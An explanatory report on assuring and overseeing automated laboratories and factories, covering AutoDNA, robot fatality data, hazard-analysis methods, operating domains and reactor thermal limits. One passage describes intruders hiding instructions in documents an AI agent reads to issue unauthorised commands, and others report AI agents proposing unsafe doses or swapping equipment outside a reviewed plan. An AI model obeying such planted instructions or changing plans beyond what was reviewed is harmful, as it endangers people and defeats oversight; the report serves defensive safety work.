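# Safety Assurance and Oversight of Automated Laboratories and Factories

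## Background: automated laboratories, factories and safety assurance

In automated laboratories and factories, machines do physical work, such as moving parts, mixing chemicals or measuring samples, with little or no human attention. Engineers have run factories this way for decades. Self-driving laboratories are newer. In these, software chooses the experiments, machines carry them out, and the results guide the next choice. Safety assurance means finding out whether such a facility is safe enough to run and justifying that conclusion to others. This has become harder since AI systems began to choose what the machines do next, because the engineers who check the equipment beforehand no longer have a complete list of what it will do.

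### From a goal to a moving machine

A factory cell is a group of machines, usually behind a fence, that performs one stage of production. Suppose an order arrives for 500 pump housings. Planning software turns the order into a list of operations and reserves the metal. A scheduler, software that assigns operations to machines and times, queues the job. At the cell, a device controller runs a stored program. The controller is typically a programmable logic controller, a rugged industrial computer that reads its sensors, works through its program and sets its outputs many times a second. Those outputs move the robot arm, close the clamp and start the drill. Sensors return the clamp's position and the motor's load, and the program starts the next step only when the readings meet that step's requirements. The count of finished parts then goes back to the planning software.

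A self-driving laboratory has much the same chain, but the goal at the top is a material with a particular property, such as a dye that absorbs light of a certain colour. Nobody knows in advance which operations will produce it. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) divide such a laboratory into automated instruments, AI that forms hypotheses and designs experiments, and orchestration software that coordinates the two and manages the data. AI can also translate the plan into instructions for the machines. AutoLabs, a system from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, designs experiments and generates the hardware files for a robot named Big Kahuna (PNNL, 2026).

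Most of the practical difficulty is in the middle of the chain. In *Integrating autonomy into automated research platforms*, Canty, Koscher and colleagues (2023) describe a platform they built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to discover small dye-like molecules. Its software predicts promising molecules, plans how to make them, groups the reactions into plates of 96 small wells, and uses the measurements to update its predictions. Four software agents each control some of the equipment. The central controller sends an agent a command that is little more than a pointer to a database entry, and the agent works out the hardware steps. The agent then replies with one of four statuses: success, equipment busy, an error the system can recover from, or an error that needs a human.

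Before starting a task, the scheduler on this platform checked that the agents involved were working and that no two tasks claimed the same equipment at the same time. It also simulated the movement of plates across the platform to check for gridlock. It could not monitor a sample left waiting between steps, because the platform had no sensors for evaporation or exposure, so it allowed no gap where a delay might spoil the sample. Safety controls that rely on feedback have the same limitation, because they can correct only what their sensors measure.

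### Automation and autonomy

People often use "automation" and "autonomy" interchangeably. Canty and colleagues define automation as making a process occur without human intervention, and autonomy as a way of working in which feedback and adaptive decision-making give the system some control over how it acts. An automatic system receives exact instructions, while an autonomous one receives a goal and some context.

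Autonomy is therefore distinct from automation, not simply a higher grade of it. An autonomous platform can leave some tasks to people, and a perfectly specified automatic process involves no choices. The boundary is blurred at the low end, since Canty and colleagues count even a controller that adjusts a heater to hold a set temperature as a small form of autonomy, so engineers speak of levels of autonomy. For safety, it is useful to ask when the sequence of operations becomes fixed. Engineers can read, test and debate the whole sequence of a fixed program before anything moves, but part of an autonomous system's sequence is determined only during the run.

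An autonomous platform can add a purification step that nobody foresaw, or recover from an error that would otherwise ruin the experiment. But Canty and colleagues also note that this autonomy reduces transparency, because the workflow the platform completes may differ substantially from the one its designer proposed.

### AutoDNA

A recent example is AutoDNA, a laboratory that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in *Nature* in November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong’s AutoDNA Coordinates Work Across More Than 20 Types* (2026), AutoDNA carries out molecular biology experiments from requests in ordinary language, using more than 20 types of instruments and robotic arms that move samples between them.

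*An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the *Nature* paper, describes the design. A planning agent drafts candidate procedures with help from an agent that searches the literature. Another agent checks each draft against the reagents in stock, and the planner drops any draft that needs reagents the laboratory cannot supply. A programming agent then writes the control code from simplified descriptions of each instrument, which the researchers call atomic services. For example, a thermal cycler, which heats and cools small tubes, has one service for setting the temperature and one for starting. An execution agent schedules and runs the code, then returns the results to the planner, which either stops or tries an improved procedure.

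One test in that paper shows how autonomous agents can change a plan. Three users submitted requests at once, and the code for one request specified a heater that another experiment was using. The agents rewrote the procedure to use a free thermal cycler instead. The change saved time and did no harm, but a safety review of the original procedure would have examined the heater rather than the thermal cycler that was used.

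In its longest published run, AutoDNA stored a sentence by Stephen Hawking in DNA and read it back. 网易科技's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026) reports that the run involved 78 DNA strands and 11,382 hardware operations, took about 203.5 hours, and recovered the text exactly. That averages about one operation every 64 seconds for eight and a half days, so no person could sensibly approve each one.

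During the run, people still cleared waste and restocked reagents and consumables when the system prompted them. VnExpress' *Tác nhân AI tự vận hành phòng thí nghiệm sinh học* (2026) mentions fresh buffer solution, new tubes and 108 extra pipette tips. Turner's *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (2026) adds that humans built and configured the laboratory, prepared the reagents, helped with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results.

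AutoDNA is good evidence that AI agents can coordinate a long and varied sequence of laboratory work, but much weaker evidence about physical safety. The demonstrations involved nucleic acids in microlitre volumes, and success meant recovering the data or matching an expert's yield. A hot, reactive or flammable process would place quite different demands on the same software.

### Why laboratories are harder to assure

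Factories repeat the same work. Once engineers have assessed a cell that drills pump housings, the assessment stays valid as long as the housing, drill and program stay the same, and each shift without an incident adds to the evidence that the cell is safe. Laboratories change the materials, equipment and procedures that such an assessment depends on.

A laboratory's procedures change because it exists to find new ones. Its materials change for the same reason, and a laboratory that makes a compound for the first time may have no record of how that compound behaves when hot. Equipment can change too, and Lee and colleagues aim to let researchers add, replace or upgrade robotic arms and instruments with little disruption. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes laboratories that the company Ginkgo Bioworks builds from wheeled carts carrying robotic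 arms. Ginkgo asked several people at a conference to suggest experiments in plain language, and by that afternoon the laboratory was running dozens of experiments at once.

Improvised parts are common too. At the A-Lab, a materials laboratory in Berkeley, California, the team at first had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it. The biomedical data scientist James Zou warns, in a commentary summarised by 网易科技, that every autonomous laboratory may become its own custom engineering project because manufacturers use different software interfaces. If so, a good safety record in one laboratory is weak evidence that another is safe.

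*Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, gradual drift, contamination and sample mix-ups among the persistent problems of biological experiments. Any of these can occur without triggering an alarm.

The contrast between factories and laboratories is one of degree, since some factories switch products every week and some laboratories run one routine test for years. Laboratories also have the large advantage of usually handling small quantities, so a mistake that would wreck a production hall may only crack a flask.

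### A reactor cell that runs overnight

An imaginary cell serves as the example throughout. In its laboratory form, a robot arm takes a 100-millilitre glass vessel of starting material from a rack and loads it into a heated reactor station. A stirrer mixes the contents, and a pump adds a measured dose of a second reagent. The reaction gives off heat, which a cooling circuit removes. Temperature and pressure sensors send readings to the device controller, and an instrument analyses the product. Planning software uses the result to choose the temperature, dose and dosing rate for the next vessel. Nobody is in the laboratory between seven in the evening and seven in the morning.

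Later the company moves the best recipe to production, where the reactor is a 1,000-litre steel tank. The robot loads large vessels of starting material at the tank's charging port, and the pump feeds the reagent through a thicker line. The reaction is the same, but the larger tank is harder to cool because heat production grows with volume, while cooling through the wall grows with surface area. For two reactors of the same shape, a 10,000-fold increase in volume leaves each litre with roughly a twentieth of the wall area (the cube root of 10,000 is about 21.5). A dosing rate that was harmless in the glass reactor may therefore overheat the tank.

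A hazard is something that can cause harm. This cell has several, including the hot reactor, the moving arm, the reagent and the heat of the reaction. Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, so one hazard can carry different risks at different hours. At midnight the room is empty, so the arm is unlikely to strike anybody, but a small fire is worse than it would be at noon because nobody is there to respond.

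The safe state is the condition that a system should reach when something goes wrong, and it differs between machines. The arm should stop moving but keep its grip on the vessel. The reactor should have its feed closed and its heater off, but its stirrer and cooling should stay on because the reagent already inside goes on reacting. A fault that cuts all the power therefore doesn't put the reactor in its safe state, since it stops the stirrer and cooling as well as the pump.

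Safety means that the risk of harm to people, property and surroundings stays acceptably low. Security is protection against people who set out to misuse, damage or take over the system. An accidental fault and an intrusion can have the same effect. For example, a pump may deliver a double dose and heat up the reactor because a part has worn out or because an intruder has changed the pump's setting. The difference matters when engineers choose safeguards, because an intruder will also try to get round the alarms.

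Product quality is whether the output meets its specification. A pump that doses slightly too little may spoil a batch without hurting anyone. When Wu and colleagues tested AutoDNA's synthesis, the main fault was a missing DNA base, at 2.35%, which is only a quality problem. Quality becomes a safety matter once someone relies on the product, for example as a medicine.

### Assurance, oversight and the structures that provide them

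Assurance means having grounds for confidence in a facility's safety, such as test results, calculations and operating history. Oversight is the power to watch and intervene. A facility can have one without the other. Scientific American describes what happens when a rack jams or a sample spills at the A-Lab at night. The robots halt and a graduate student receives an alert, and the student can log in from bed, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem. This oversight works as long as a halted laboratory can safely wait. In the reactor cell, where heat might build up within minutes, a student who logs in after twenty minutes can watch but do little else. People already disagree about whether AutoDNA gives them enough oversight.

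Several structures will protect the reactor cell. An operating domain states in writing the conditions under which the cell may run, including its permitted reagents, temperatures and quantities. Physical safeguards, such as a valve that closes the feed at a set temperature or an interlock that stops the arm when someone opens the door, act regardless of what the planning software has chosen. Command checks examine each instruction before it reaches a machine and can refuse it. Access control and cybersecurity limit who can give the cell work or change its settings. Screening examines the purpose of a request, which AutoDNA's simulation of its own code does not do. An audit trail records each action or change, who or what made it, when and why. An accountable person, whose name everyone on the site knows, has the duty and the authority to approve, stop or release work. Continuing review covers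 changes and events after start-up, such as a new pump, a software update or a near miss, which is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A safety case combines the evidence from all of these into a structured argument that the cell is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting, so the production tank needs a different argument from the glass vessel.

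## How automated laboratories and factories fail

An automated facility can fail even when every machine in it works as its maker intended. The software may issue a harmful command or use an outdated record, or two devices may fit together badly. Parts can also break, and people can make mistakes. The reactor cell can fail in any of these ways.

### Dangerous commands and outdated records

Suppose the planning software orders 20 millilitres of the second reagent to be added over four minutes instead of the 40 minutes used for earlier vessels. The command is valid because the pump can run at that speed and the volume fits the vessel. Each millilitre releases 0.6 kilojoules as it reacts, so the dose releases 12 kilojoules. Over 40 minutes that averages 5 watts, which is within the 20 watts the cooling circuit can remove. Over four minutes it averages 50 watts, and the 30 watts the circuit can't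 remove heat the liquid. If the liquid takes 160 joules to warm by one degree, it ends up 45 °C hotter, and at that temperature other reactions may start and release more heat.

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety design for self-driving laboratories, uses the term "Syntax-to-Safety Gap" for the difference between a well-formed command and a safe one. It describes an AI planner that proposed adding all of a catalyst at once to finish a reaction sooner. A simulation predicted that the temperature would spike to 300 °C, more than the reactor could handle. The software rejected the command, and the planner then proposed adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. If the simulation modeled a reaction inaccurately, this kind of check could approve a dangerous command.

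A command can also be wrong because conditions have changed since they were recorded. The planner relies on a record of what a reagent bottle contains and cannot check the bottle itself. *ChemTriage* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a synthesis that uses 120.5 millilitres of a magnesium reagent. At a strength of 0.48 moles per litre, that volume supplies the 0.058 moles that the reaction needs. At 0.20 moles per litre, it supplies only 0.024 moles, and the batch probably fails. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because software that calculates the volume from a recorded strength of 0.20 will deliver 2.4 times the intended amount if the bottle holds 0.48.

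Lost messages can have a similar effect. The pump delivers its dose, but the network drops the confirmation. The planner marks the step as failed and repeats it, so the vessel receives two doses while the record shows one.

### Bad combinations and faulty sensors

Two devices that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. For example, a robot arm may stop when someone opens the cell door, while a reactor station holds its temperature until the arm removes the vessel. If the product starts to decompose after ten minutes at that temperature, then even though neither device has malfunctioned, leaving the door open too long can cause the product to decompose.

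Software components can interact just as badly. Zhang and colleagues tested a committee of AI reviewers that examined synthesis plans before a laboratory ran them. Specialist models looked for different hazards, another model acted as arbiter, and a simple program turned their findings into a decision. The program discarded any objection that lacked a link to a specific record and approved the plan if no objections remained. In one case, the arbiter rejected a plan but the program approved it.

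A faulty sensor affects every system that uses its readings. Suppose the temperature probe works loose and hangs just above the liquid, where it reads 45 °C while the liquid is at 60 °C. The controller turns up the heater. The planner records the recipe as running cooler than it does and uses that error to choose the next recipe. If the automatic shut-off uses the same probe, it won't stop the overheating. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one event disables several supposedly independent safeguards.

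### People inside a robot's reach

The best evidence about physical harm comes from factories. For *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) used a national census of fatal work injuries that draws on death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news reports and government records. The census had no separate code for robots, so Layne searched the written descriptions for terms such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", and read each match to confirm that a robot was involved.

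The search found 41 deaths in 26 years, 32 of them in manufacturing. Of the 41 deaths, 34 involved stationary robots and seven involved mobile ones. Robots used in die casting and injection moulding, which force molten metal or plastic into a mould, accounted for six deaths. Robotic forklifts and welders accounted for four each, and presses for three. In 32 of the 41 deaths, the robot was moving under its own power when it made contact with the victim.

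Maintenance was under way in at least 24 of the 41 cases. Seventeen descriptions include the type of maintenance, and in 12 of those it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. A robot stopped by a jam may look switched off while it is waiting for a signal. When a worker steps in and clears the jam or touches a sensor, the robot starts again.

Layne cites official investigations of three such cases. In Nebraska, a robotic platform struck and killed a worker who had accidentally tripped a light sensor. In Michigan, an injection moulding machine began its cycle while a worker was on top of the robot looking for tools. Washington State investigators reported in 2018 that a laser-guided forklift in a warehouse reactivated and crushed a worker who was removing debris from it. None of these workers had properly shut down the robot and locked its power off, a precaution called lockout.

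In a facility that runs unattended, people are near the machines less often, but the jobs that still bring them inside, such as clearing jams, are the ones in which many of the deaths have occurred. An empty building also delays rescue. In the first robot-related death in the United States, at a car plant in 1979, the robot kept working and nobody found the victim for another 30 minutes.

Deaths stayed between seven and nine in each period of about five years, while yearly robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. This suggests the risk per robot may have fallen, but Layne's study doesn't include the number of workers exposed, which is needed to calculate a death rate.

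Most of the cases appear to have involved traditional industrial robots, which are large and powerful. Laboratory arms are often smaller, but they may hold needles or glass. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes collision tests by the German Aerospace Center, mainly with a lightweight robot, using sharp tools and soft materials such as lamb tissue. Without collision detection, the tools penetrated deep into the tissue, so a light arm is not automatically safe to stand beside.

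### Failures that look like normal operation

Some failures give no sign that anything is wrong. *Safe-SDL* describes an AI-directed synthesis that made an unexpected by-product along with the intended compound. The two had the same mass, and the standard instrument, a mass spectrometer, initially failed to tell them apart. The system continued to the next steps and produced a complex mixture. The harm was mainly scientific, but without correct data on what a vessel contains, software cannot predict how the contents will react. Misread measurements can also damage a laboratory's reputation, as when outside chemists disputed whether the A-Lab had made the new materials it reported.

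An intruder may issue an unauthorised order by using a stolen password or by hiding an instruction in a document that an AI agent will read. If the order requests a dose within a pump's range, the pump cannot distinguish it from a legitimate order. *Safe-SDL* describes an added risk in cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, because commands travel over a network where an intruder might insert others.

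Small changes can invalidate earlier safety work. If a technician replaces the tubing in a reagent pump with tubing that is 25% wider inside, each turn of the pump delivers about 56% more reagent, because the pump squeezes a fixed length of tube per turn (1.25 squared is about 1.56). The controller counts turns, so it does not detect the difference. Larger batches can also invalidate safety work, and T2 Laboratories in Florida had increased its batch size before its reactor exploded in 2007. AI agents can make changes too. AutoDNA's agents, for example, replaced a heater with a thermal cycler.

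People may receive a warning and not act on it. Suppose a stirrer motor starts to draw more current at nine in the evening because the mixture is thickening. The software emails an address that six people share, and each assumes that someone else is dealing with it. By two in the morning the stirrer has stopped. Operators can also miss an important warning among hundreds of others, as happened before the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales.

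### Can AI models recognise the hazards?

It would help if an AI that chooses experiments could also recognise their dangers. LabSafety Bench, an early benchmark for this ability, tests whether models can identify hazards, assess risks and predict the consequences of unsafe actions. It uses multiple-choice questions and open-ended questions about laboratory scenarios. According to *Safe-SDL*, the first models tested often missed hazards in complex scenarios.

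Later tests use images and records from real laboratories. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses 164 tasks recorded by cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood. Models had to answer multiple-choice questions about the scenes and, in their own words, name the unsafe factors, explain the hazard and plan what to do. The researchers scored the open-ended answers against lists written by human annotators. The correct plan was sometimes to stop or refuse.

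GPT-5.2 scored 76.4% on the multiple-choice questions but 53.7% overall on the open ones, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 77.1% and 52.6%. People scored 92.0% and 87.3%. The models were much better at picking the right answer from a list than at noticing the hazard unprompted, so a multiple-choice score is weak evidence of how a model would do in a laboratory.

*LabOPBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested a wider range of decisions, including what an observation means and what to do next. Experienced researchers wrote its 756 questions from real laboratory photographs, instrument readings and records. On a subset of 100 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 43.7%, compared with 31.0% for five undergraduates and 45.9% for five people at PhD level. The models' most common errors were misreading the evidence and giving answers that conflicted with it. The low human scores show that the marking was strict,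 so the model's score doesn't mean it would cause an accident more than half the time.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether AI reviewers notice when one local record makes a plan unworkable. They took procedures from 34 publications and wrote three versions of the laboratory's records for each. In the first version, the records supported the plan, and the reviewer should approve it. In the second, a crucial fact was missing, and the reviewer should ask a human. In the third, a record contradicted the plan, and the reviewer should reject it.

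GPT-5.6 Sol was right 59.4% of the time on average across the three versions, compared with 33% for guessing. A workflow that made the models link each requirement to a record reached 70.8% on the same cases. When the models only had to judge a single quantity, they were right at least 93.8% of the time. So they could usually read the numbers but had more trouble judging what those numbers meant for the whole plan.

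Newer models have replaced all of these and may well score higher, but even a perfect score would leave much about a working laboratory unknown. A laboratory may have no sensor to collect the evidence that a written test supplies. The test also does not show whether a refusal would stop the pump, or stop it in time.

Long runs also expose errors that a short test would miss. If the software made one bad decision in a thousand operations, a run like AutoDNA's, with 11,382 operations, would contain about 11 bad decisions, while a test of 100 questions would probably contain none. A model with a poor score may still work safely in a laboratory whose physical safeguards stop its mistakes.

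### Three ways of finding hazards in advance

Engineers can identify how a system could fail before an accident happens. Three widely used methods do this from different starting points, and one step of the reactor cell shows how they differ. In this step, the pump adds 20 millilitres of reagent over 40 minutes while the stirrer runs and the cooling circuit holds the vessel at 60 °C.

**Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA)** goes through the equipment part by part. For each part, a team writes down how it could fail, what would happen and how anyone would notice. For example, the pump tubing could wear and deliver too little reagent, the feed valve could stick open and let reagent run into the vessel after the pump has stopped, or the temperature probe could read low.

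Teams often score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores. A stuck valve might score 9 × 2 × 7 = 126 and worn tubing 3 × 7 × 6 = 126, although the valve could start a fire and the tubing would only spoil a product. A team that ranks failures by the combined score alone can therefore set the wrong priorities.

In a **hazard and operability study (HAZOP)**, a team examines how a process could deviate from its intended operation. To identify deviations, the team combines guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and temperature. For each deviation, it looks for causes, consequences and existing safeguards.

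Under "more flow", the team finds the stuck valve, but also the wider tubing and the four-minute dose. "No flow" may mean an empty bottle, in which case the software records a dose the vessel never received. "Reverse flow" is a less obvious danger, in which pressure in the vessel could push the hot mixture back up the line and into the reagent bottle, where it would mix with the whole supply. FMEA could easily miss this if the line has no valve to prevent backflow, because the parts list would then contain nothing whose failure causes it.

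In **system-theoretic process analysis (STPA)**, a team starts from the harms to avoid and draws a diagram of who or what controls what. Here, the planner instructs the device controller, the controller runs the pump, and sensors report back. For each control action, the team asks when taking it or not taking it would be unsafe, and what would happen if it came too early or too late, or lasted too long or not long enough.

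Starting the dose is unsafe if the stirrer isn't turning, because the reagent collects unmixed and much of it may react at once if the stirrer restarts. The team next asks why the controller might start the dose anyway. The controller may record the stirrer as running because it sent the start command, even though no sensor confirms movement. The remedy is a rule that the pump cannot run until a sensor detects the stirrer turning.

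STPA also finds doses that last too long. For example, someone opens the door halfway through a 20-millilitre dose, and the cell pauses. The software then restarts the dose from the beginning, so the vessel receives 30 millilitres even though no part has broken.

The methods overlap, and a careful team could find most of these problems with any of them. But FMEA makes it easiest to see which parts need maintenance or a backup, HAZOP is best at finding physical deviations, and STPA suits problems with software, timing and mistaken assumptions. HAZOP is harder to use in a self-driving laboratory because the intended flow changes from one run to the next, so the team has to study a range of recipes.

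The team cannot use any of these methods to determine how much heat an unfamiliar reaction produces. Somebody has to measure it, usually on a small scale in a calorimeter.

### Gaps in the accident data

Nobody can reliably say how often these failures happen, and even the number of deaths is uncertain. Layne's count of 41 deaths is probably too low, because the search depended on particular words appearing in short descriptions. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* reported an earlier NIOSH count of 61 deaths for 1992 to 2015, which is about 50% more deaths in a shorter period.

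Injury data have similar problems. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 accidents that injured robot operators in South Korea from 2009 to 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing. In the United States, *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020* (2026) also had to rely on a keyword search. Washington State's investigators use keyword searches too, and CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety* says a standard classification of robot-related injuries would help them. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, an analysis of severe injury reports to the US workplace safety regulator, calls for more structured and detailed descriptions.

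Accidents in academic laboratories are less well documented. Chemistry World's *What we need to know to make our labs safer* reports that nobody knows how big the problem is, and that little is known about why major accidents happen. Some of the evidence comes from a single laboratory. In *Cases of near misses in chemical laboratories of universities and their countermeasures*, Akitsu and Nakane (2024) collected accounts from six graduate students in their own laboratory in Japan. One student had tripped over the cord of a heated oil bath and almost dropped the equipment. Such accounts help that laboratory improve, but they don't show how common near misses are elsewhere. They also depend on a person being there to notice, so an unattended laboratory would need sensors or cameras to record the same kind of event.

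For self-driving laboratories, *Safe-SDL* lists overheated reactions, robot collisions, mixed-up materials and lapses in biological containment, but it gives no dates, places or totals. It also suggests that a laboratory could move to more autonomous operation after, typically, hundreds of operations without an incident. That is weak statistical evidence of safety, because even after 300 similar and independent operations without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 1% (at the 95% confidence level). At that rate, a laboratory that performs a thousand operations a week would average about ten accidents a week. The calculation also assumes that future operations resemble past ones, which is often untrue in a laboratory that keeps trying new things.

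### Matching failures to safeguards

Because there is so little accident data, designers have to work mainly from the ways a system could fail. The table pairs each failure with the main structure that should prevent it, though preventing most failures takes more than one.

| Failure | Main structure | What it does in the reactor cell |
|---|---|---|
| A valid command has a dangerous effect | Operating domain and command checks | Set a maximum dosing rate and refuse faster doses |
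| A software record no longer matches the equipment | Traceable records | Link each bottle to its measured strength and each dose to a sensor reading |
| Devices are safe alone but unsafe together | Safety case | Requires evidence about the whole cell, including what happens when one device stops |
| A sensor is faulty | Physical safeguards | Close the feed using a separate temperature probe |
| A person is inside a robot's reach | Physical safeguards | Stop the arm when the door opens, and let workers lock its power off |
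| Nobody notices a wrong result or product | Traceable records | Keep the raw measurements so that others can check the result by a second method |
| Someone places an unauthorised order | Access control and screening | Verify who sent the order and examine its purpose |
| Nobody reviews a change | Continuing review | Requires a test of the pump after new tubing goes in |
| Nobody owns a warning | Accountable person | Receives the warning and has the authority to stop the cell |

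## Setting the conditions under which the system may run

A system should not start outside its operating domain, and if it is already running, it should go to its safe state. A shortened version of the reactor cell's written conditions for night runs might look like this.

| Subject | Condition for an unattended night run |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Load, heat, dose, stir, cool and analyse, but no cleaning or repairs |
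| Materials | Listed chemicals only, from bottles that a chemist has tested in the past 30 days |
| Quantities | At most 90 millilitres of liquid in a vessel, and 12 vessels a night |
| Temperature | 55 to 65 °C in the vessel |
| Equipment | Stirrer, pump and cooling circuit have passed that day's test |
| People | Nobody inside the fence |
| Staffing | A chemist on call who can arrive within 30 minutes |
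| Sensors | Two working temperature probes, a stirrer sensor and a coolant flow meter |

The state of the equipment is easy to leave out of the operating conditions. ESCIS's *Thermal Process Safety* (1993), a guide from the Swiss chemical industry's safety commission, describes an accident at a reactor after someone mistakenly moved the stirrer to its highest position during a check. When the next batch started, the stirrer did not reach the liquid. The two reactants settled in layers, and the temperature probe was in the cold lower layer, so the control system turned the steam heating fully on. As the vessel filled, the stirrer touched the liquid and mixed the hot reactants, and the reaction ruptured the reactor's cover. A condition that the liquid must cover the stirrer would have stopped the batch from starting.

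### Where the idea comes from

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from automated driving. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes its definition from SAE J3016, the standard for levels of driving automation. The standard defines an ODD as the conditions in which designers specifically intended a driving system to work, including restrictions on place, weather and time of day. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle limited to a fixed area, daylight and speeds of no more than 25 miles per hour.

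Once the conditions are written down, guidance from the University of York asks developers to show that an automated vehicle is safe within them, detects when they no longer hold, and then either reaches a safe state or hands control to a human driver. Developers who cannot show this may have to restrict the conditions further. An unattended laboratory has no operator to take over, so it depends more heavily on reaching a safe state by itself.

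Machinery safety has an older concept called intended use. ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing machinery risks, defines it as use that follows the manufacturer's instructions, and also requires designers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. But the instructions are written for the people who buy and operate the machine, whereas an AI-directed laboratory has to check its own conditions before every run.

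Drug manufacturers use a third version, the design space. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q8 (R2) on pharmaceutical development* (2017) defines it as the combination of material properties and process settings that a company has shown to assure quality. A company may adjust its process freely inside an approved design space, but moving outside it counts as a change and normally needs the regulator's approval. The guideline also warns that a set of separately tested ranges does not make a design space, because settings interact. The same applies to operating domains. A design space differs in that it protects product quality, so a recipe inside it could make good medicine and still overheat the reactor.

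### Turning rules into constraints

Software can enforce a domain only if it can compare each condition with a measurement. *Safe-SDL* therefore describes the laboratory's state as a list of numbers, x, such as temperatures, positions and stock levels, and defines the domain as

C = {x : c_i(x) ≤ 0 for every i}

The domain C contains every state x for which each constraint function c_i is zero or negative. Here are three rules of the reactor cell written in this form.

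- The vessel must not exceed 65 °C. If T is its temperature, c₁ = T − 65. At 62 °C this gives −3, which is allowed, and at 67 °C it gives +2, which is not.
- The pump may run only if the stirrer turns at 200 revolutions a minute or more. If F is the pump's flow and N the stirrer's speed, c₂ = F × (200 − N). With the pump off, F is zero and the rule holds at any stirrer speed.
- The arm may have power only when nobody is inside the fence. If A is 1 when the arm has power and 0 when it doesn't, and P is the number of people inside, c₃ = A × P.

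A system can satisfy every such rule and still be about to break one. A vessel at 60 °C satisfies the first rule, but it may contain enough unreacted reagent to reach 100 °C if the cooling fails. *Safe-SDL* therefore adds a safety envelope, the set of states from which the system can be guaranteed to stay within its limits. Software can use control barrier functions to keep the system inside this envelope.

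Some limits are easy to translate into software checks. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google, describes a digital twin (a computer model kept in step with the equipment) that stores the dimensions of every container. When an AI agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough, the software blocked the move because the tips spanned at least 72.0 millimetres and the trough was 71.2 millimetres long, so the agent switched to seven tips.

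Other conditions are hard to write because nobody has thought of them. In the same laboratory, an agent diluted dyes with the pipette tips resting on the floor of each well. Dense dye collected there, so about 70% of it carried over at each step instead of 50%. A person found the cause by watching video of the wells, and the agent then kept the tips 1.5 millimetres above the floor. The experiments used only dye and water, so the only harm from the missing condition was lost time.

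An unknown impurity is even harder to constrain, because a constraint compares a quantity with a limit, and nobody can measure the amount of a substance they don't know is there. The British workplace safety regulator, HSE, describes tests on a few milligrams of material that can show how contaminants affect the temperature at which it decomposes, but a chemist has to choose which contaminants to try. The domain can instead limit things that correlate with purity, such as the supplier, the age of the bottle and the result of a small trial reaction. These limits will catch many bad bottles but not all.

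In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) tested a small operating domain at the University of Toronto with an AI agent that chose which chemical samples to inject into an analyser. A researcher first approved the goal, the measurement method, the volume of each injection, the number of injections and the permitted samples. The agent then worked for up to eight and a half hours without a message from a person. Checks refused or deferred 12 of its 465 calls to software tools, mostly because the analyser was busy or the agent had repeated a request. The agent never exceeded the injection limit or submitted an unapproved method.

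The injection limit could be changed without going through the approval step. About 20 minutes after approving a limit of 20 injections, the researcher asked for every sample to be measured and raised the limit to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went directly into the campaign's record. The agent used exactly 20 injections, so no harm followed, but a temperature limit that could be changed the same way would offer little protection. Liu and colleagues also note that their checks don't judge whether an experiment is chemically hazardous.

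### Working out a thermal limit

The most important chemical limit for the reactor cell is how fast the pump may add reagent. The calculation starts from the worst case, in which cooling stops and all the heat stays in the liquid.

Take a recipe a little weaker than the 12-kilojoule one in the earlier example. Each mole of reagent releases 100 kilojoules, which is ordinary for an industrial reaction. (ESCIS lists about 65 for diazotisation and 130 for nitration.) The full dose amounts to 1 mole per litre of final mixture, and warming a litre by one degree takes 1.8 kilojoules, a typical figure for an organic liquid. If the whole dose reacted at once, the temperature would rise by

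ΔT = (100 kJ/mol × 1 mol/L) ÷ (1.8 kJ/L per °C) ≈ 56 °C

Chemists call this the adiabatic temperature rise. Usually some of the reagent has already reacted and the cooling has removed its heat, so only the unreacted fraction, u, matters:

peak temperature = current temperature + u × 56 °C

If the cooling fails at 60 °C with half the dose unreacted, the temperature rises to about 88 °C. Nomen and Sempere (2022), in *Revisiting Thermal Safety*, call this peak the maximum temperature of the synthesis reaction. The figure holds only if the feed stops immediately, as Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary* states. If the pump keeps running, the peak will be higher.

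Whether 88 °C is dangerous depends on the mixture's boiling point and decomposition limit. Suppose these are 82 °C and 95 °C, so the mixture would boil but stay below the decomposition limit. Boiling carries heat away if a condenser can handle the vapour, but in a sealed vessel it raises the pressure. The decomposition limit is the temperature at which, without cooling, the mixture would take 24 hours to reach its fastest rate of decomposition. Nomen and Sempere explain that engineers used to accept eight hours. They also warn that decomposition can release ten times as much energy as the intended reaction, along with gas that can burst the reactor.

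To avoid boiling as well, the team caps the peak temperature at 77 °C, five degrees below the boiling point. At 60 °C, the unreacted fraction must then stay below (77 − 60) ÷ 56, or about 30%.

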